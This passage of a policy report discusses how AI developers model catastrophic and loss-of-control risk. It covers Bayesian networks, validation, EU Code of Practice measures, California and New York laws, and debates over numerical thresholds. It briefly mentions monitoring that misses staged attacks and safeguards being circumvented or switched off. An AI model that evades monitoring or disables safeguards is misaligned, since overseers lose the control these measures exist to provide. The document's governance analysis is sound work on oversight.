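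The second approach, which Jackson and colleagues had proposed earlier, uses a Bayesian network. The network represents the factors that together determine whether a threat crosses a threshold, including the strength of the defences, instead of following individual attacks. Crossing the threshold would trigger a response agreed beforehand, such as an audit or a pause. Suppose the rule requires a pause when the probability of serious damage exceeds 10 percent. If a test result raises the network's estimate from 4 to 12 percent, the developer must pause.

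A scenario-based model is easier to follow step by step, while a network better represents connected causes and new evidence. Both were developed for cyberattacks, so neither has been shown to work for setting a loss-of-control threshold. Either can also leave out causes of harm. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models used to set thresholds may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, whereas rough estimates may be enough to rank safeguards.

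Adding detail to a model may not help. Five uncertain inputs form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten form 45. Some workshop participants doubted that the available data justified more complex models, which can appear more accurate while depending on more guesses.

Validation is harder still, because there are no past catastrophes to check a whole model against. Jackson and colleagues propose testing parts of the model. For example, researchers could run a controlled trial to measure how much an AI system helps novices with a task, compare the result with the model's estimate, and then use the result to update the model.

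Analysts can also vary the inputs to see whether the safeguards keep the same order of importance. If they do, errors in those inputs matter less, but the risk model may still omit the main route to catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues therefore also recommend recording the evidence behind every assumption. A more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption should trigger a review before the next scheduled one.

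The workshop participants did not settle who should build and maintain the models. Some wanted developers to produce a basic risk model and outside evaluators to challenge or extend it with independent information. Developers know their systems best, but they benefit from a low risk estimate. The participants thought that organisations should not audit developers they sell services to.

Outsiders need enough information to find mistakes in a model, but publishing the details could also help attackers. Jackson and colleagues suggest publishing the general findings and giving trusted technical bodies more detail. Developers may also need legal protection to disclose a danger they cannot yet fix.

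An international body could compare models from different groups, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. Jackson and colleagues warn that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure and that its reports have tended to be too conservative. An AI panel would face similar pressure from governments and companies.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models' cyber and physical security, according to CSET, the Georgetown research centre. The Code of Practice describes one way to comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show compliance in another way.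 The signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency, AICEP, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them for new models since August 2026 and will be able to do so for older models from August 2027.

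The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers risk modelling. Four of its measures matter most here:

- Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model each systemic risk with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", building on scenarios they have already developed.
- Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm.
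- Measure 4.1 requires them to define what level of risk is acceptable, justify it and include a safety margin.
- Measure 4.2 allows them to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

The Code does not require numerical probabilities. Measure 3.4 allows a percentage range, a rating such as "moderate", or a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Measure 3.3 does not prescribe fault trees or any other method. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the state of the art and that experts disagree on it, so the duty may become more demanding as methods improve.

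For loss of control, signatories must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may add other measures, such as the model's inclinations or estimates of the risk. The safety margin must allow for later gains in capability, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that someone circumvents or turns off. Signatories must also describe the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. A fault tree would help, because its basic events include many of those conditions.

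According to Jackson and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish their assessments and safeguards. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to establish and disclose safety frameworks for severe harms and to report critical safety incidents.

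On this account, California's law quantifies the size of the harm but not its probability, and New York's duties concern frameworks and reporting. Jackson and colleagues add that the AI Act and the Californian law leave most details of the risk assessment undefined. A developer could therefore use a detailed fault tree with probabilities, but these rules give it little reason to choose one over a well-argued qualitative assessment.

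### Numerical thresholds and their critics

Supporters of numerical thresholds argue that they are easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether an estimate exceeds 0.1 percent, while two people may disagree about whether a risk is "low" even when they agree on everything else. Murray and colleagues add that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and damage does not increase, someone can review the model, whereas a prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to refute.

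Estimates of the risk of losing control are harder to check. The cyber model predicts yearly damage, which analysts can compare with later records, but a 0.1 percent risk of losing control is compatible with many years without such a loss. Numbers for the lower branches, such as how often monitoring misses a staged attack, are easier to check.

Critics object that a figure such as 0.1 percent looks like a measurement even when it rests on a few experts' guesses. Giving a range is more honest but may leave the decision open. If experts put the risk between 0.01 and 3 percent and the tolerance is 0.1 percent, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer cannot proceed if it must show that the risk is below the tolerance, but it can if the regulator must show that the risk is above it.

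People may also adjust the numbers to fit the decision they want. Suppose a developer estimates a risk of 0.3 percent by multiplying five factors, and the tolerance is 0.1 percent. Lowering each factor by a fifth reduces the estimate to 0.098 percent. Each change might be well within the range of expert opinion, so a reviewer who checked them one by one might find nothing wrong.

Ratings in words are at least as easy to adjust, and they give a reviewer fewer steps to inspect. The better protection is to fix the tolerance, the structure of the tree and the method for combining estimates before anyone sees the test results. Campos and colleagues also want the executive who oversees the risk process to be separate from the managers who make the decisions, and independent auditors to check both. These measures make manipulation harder, but they cannot correct a mistaken assumption that the experts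 share.

A numerical limit may also encourage developers to accept risk up to that limit instead of making their systems as safe as they can. Aviation partly addresses this with the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this principle, a developer whose risk was 0.09 percent would still have to adopt a cheap safeguard that lowered it to 0.05 percent.

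The EU Code largely places the burden of proof on the developer, which must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and allow a margin for error. But the developer also chooses the criteria and makes the first judgement, so how well this works depends heavily on whether the AI Office can and will challenge the developer.
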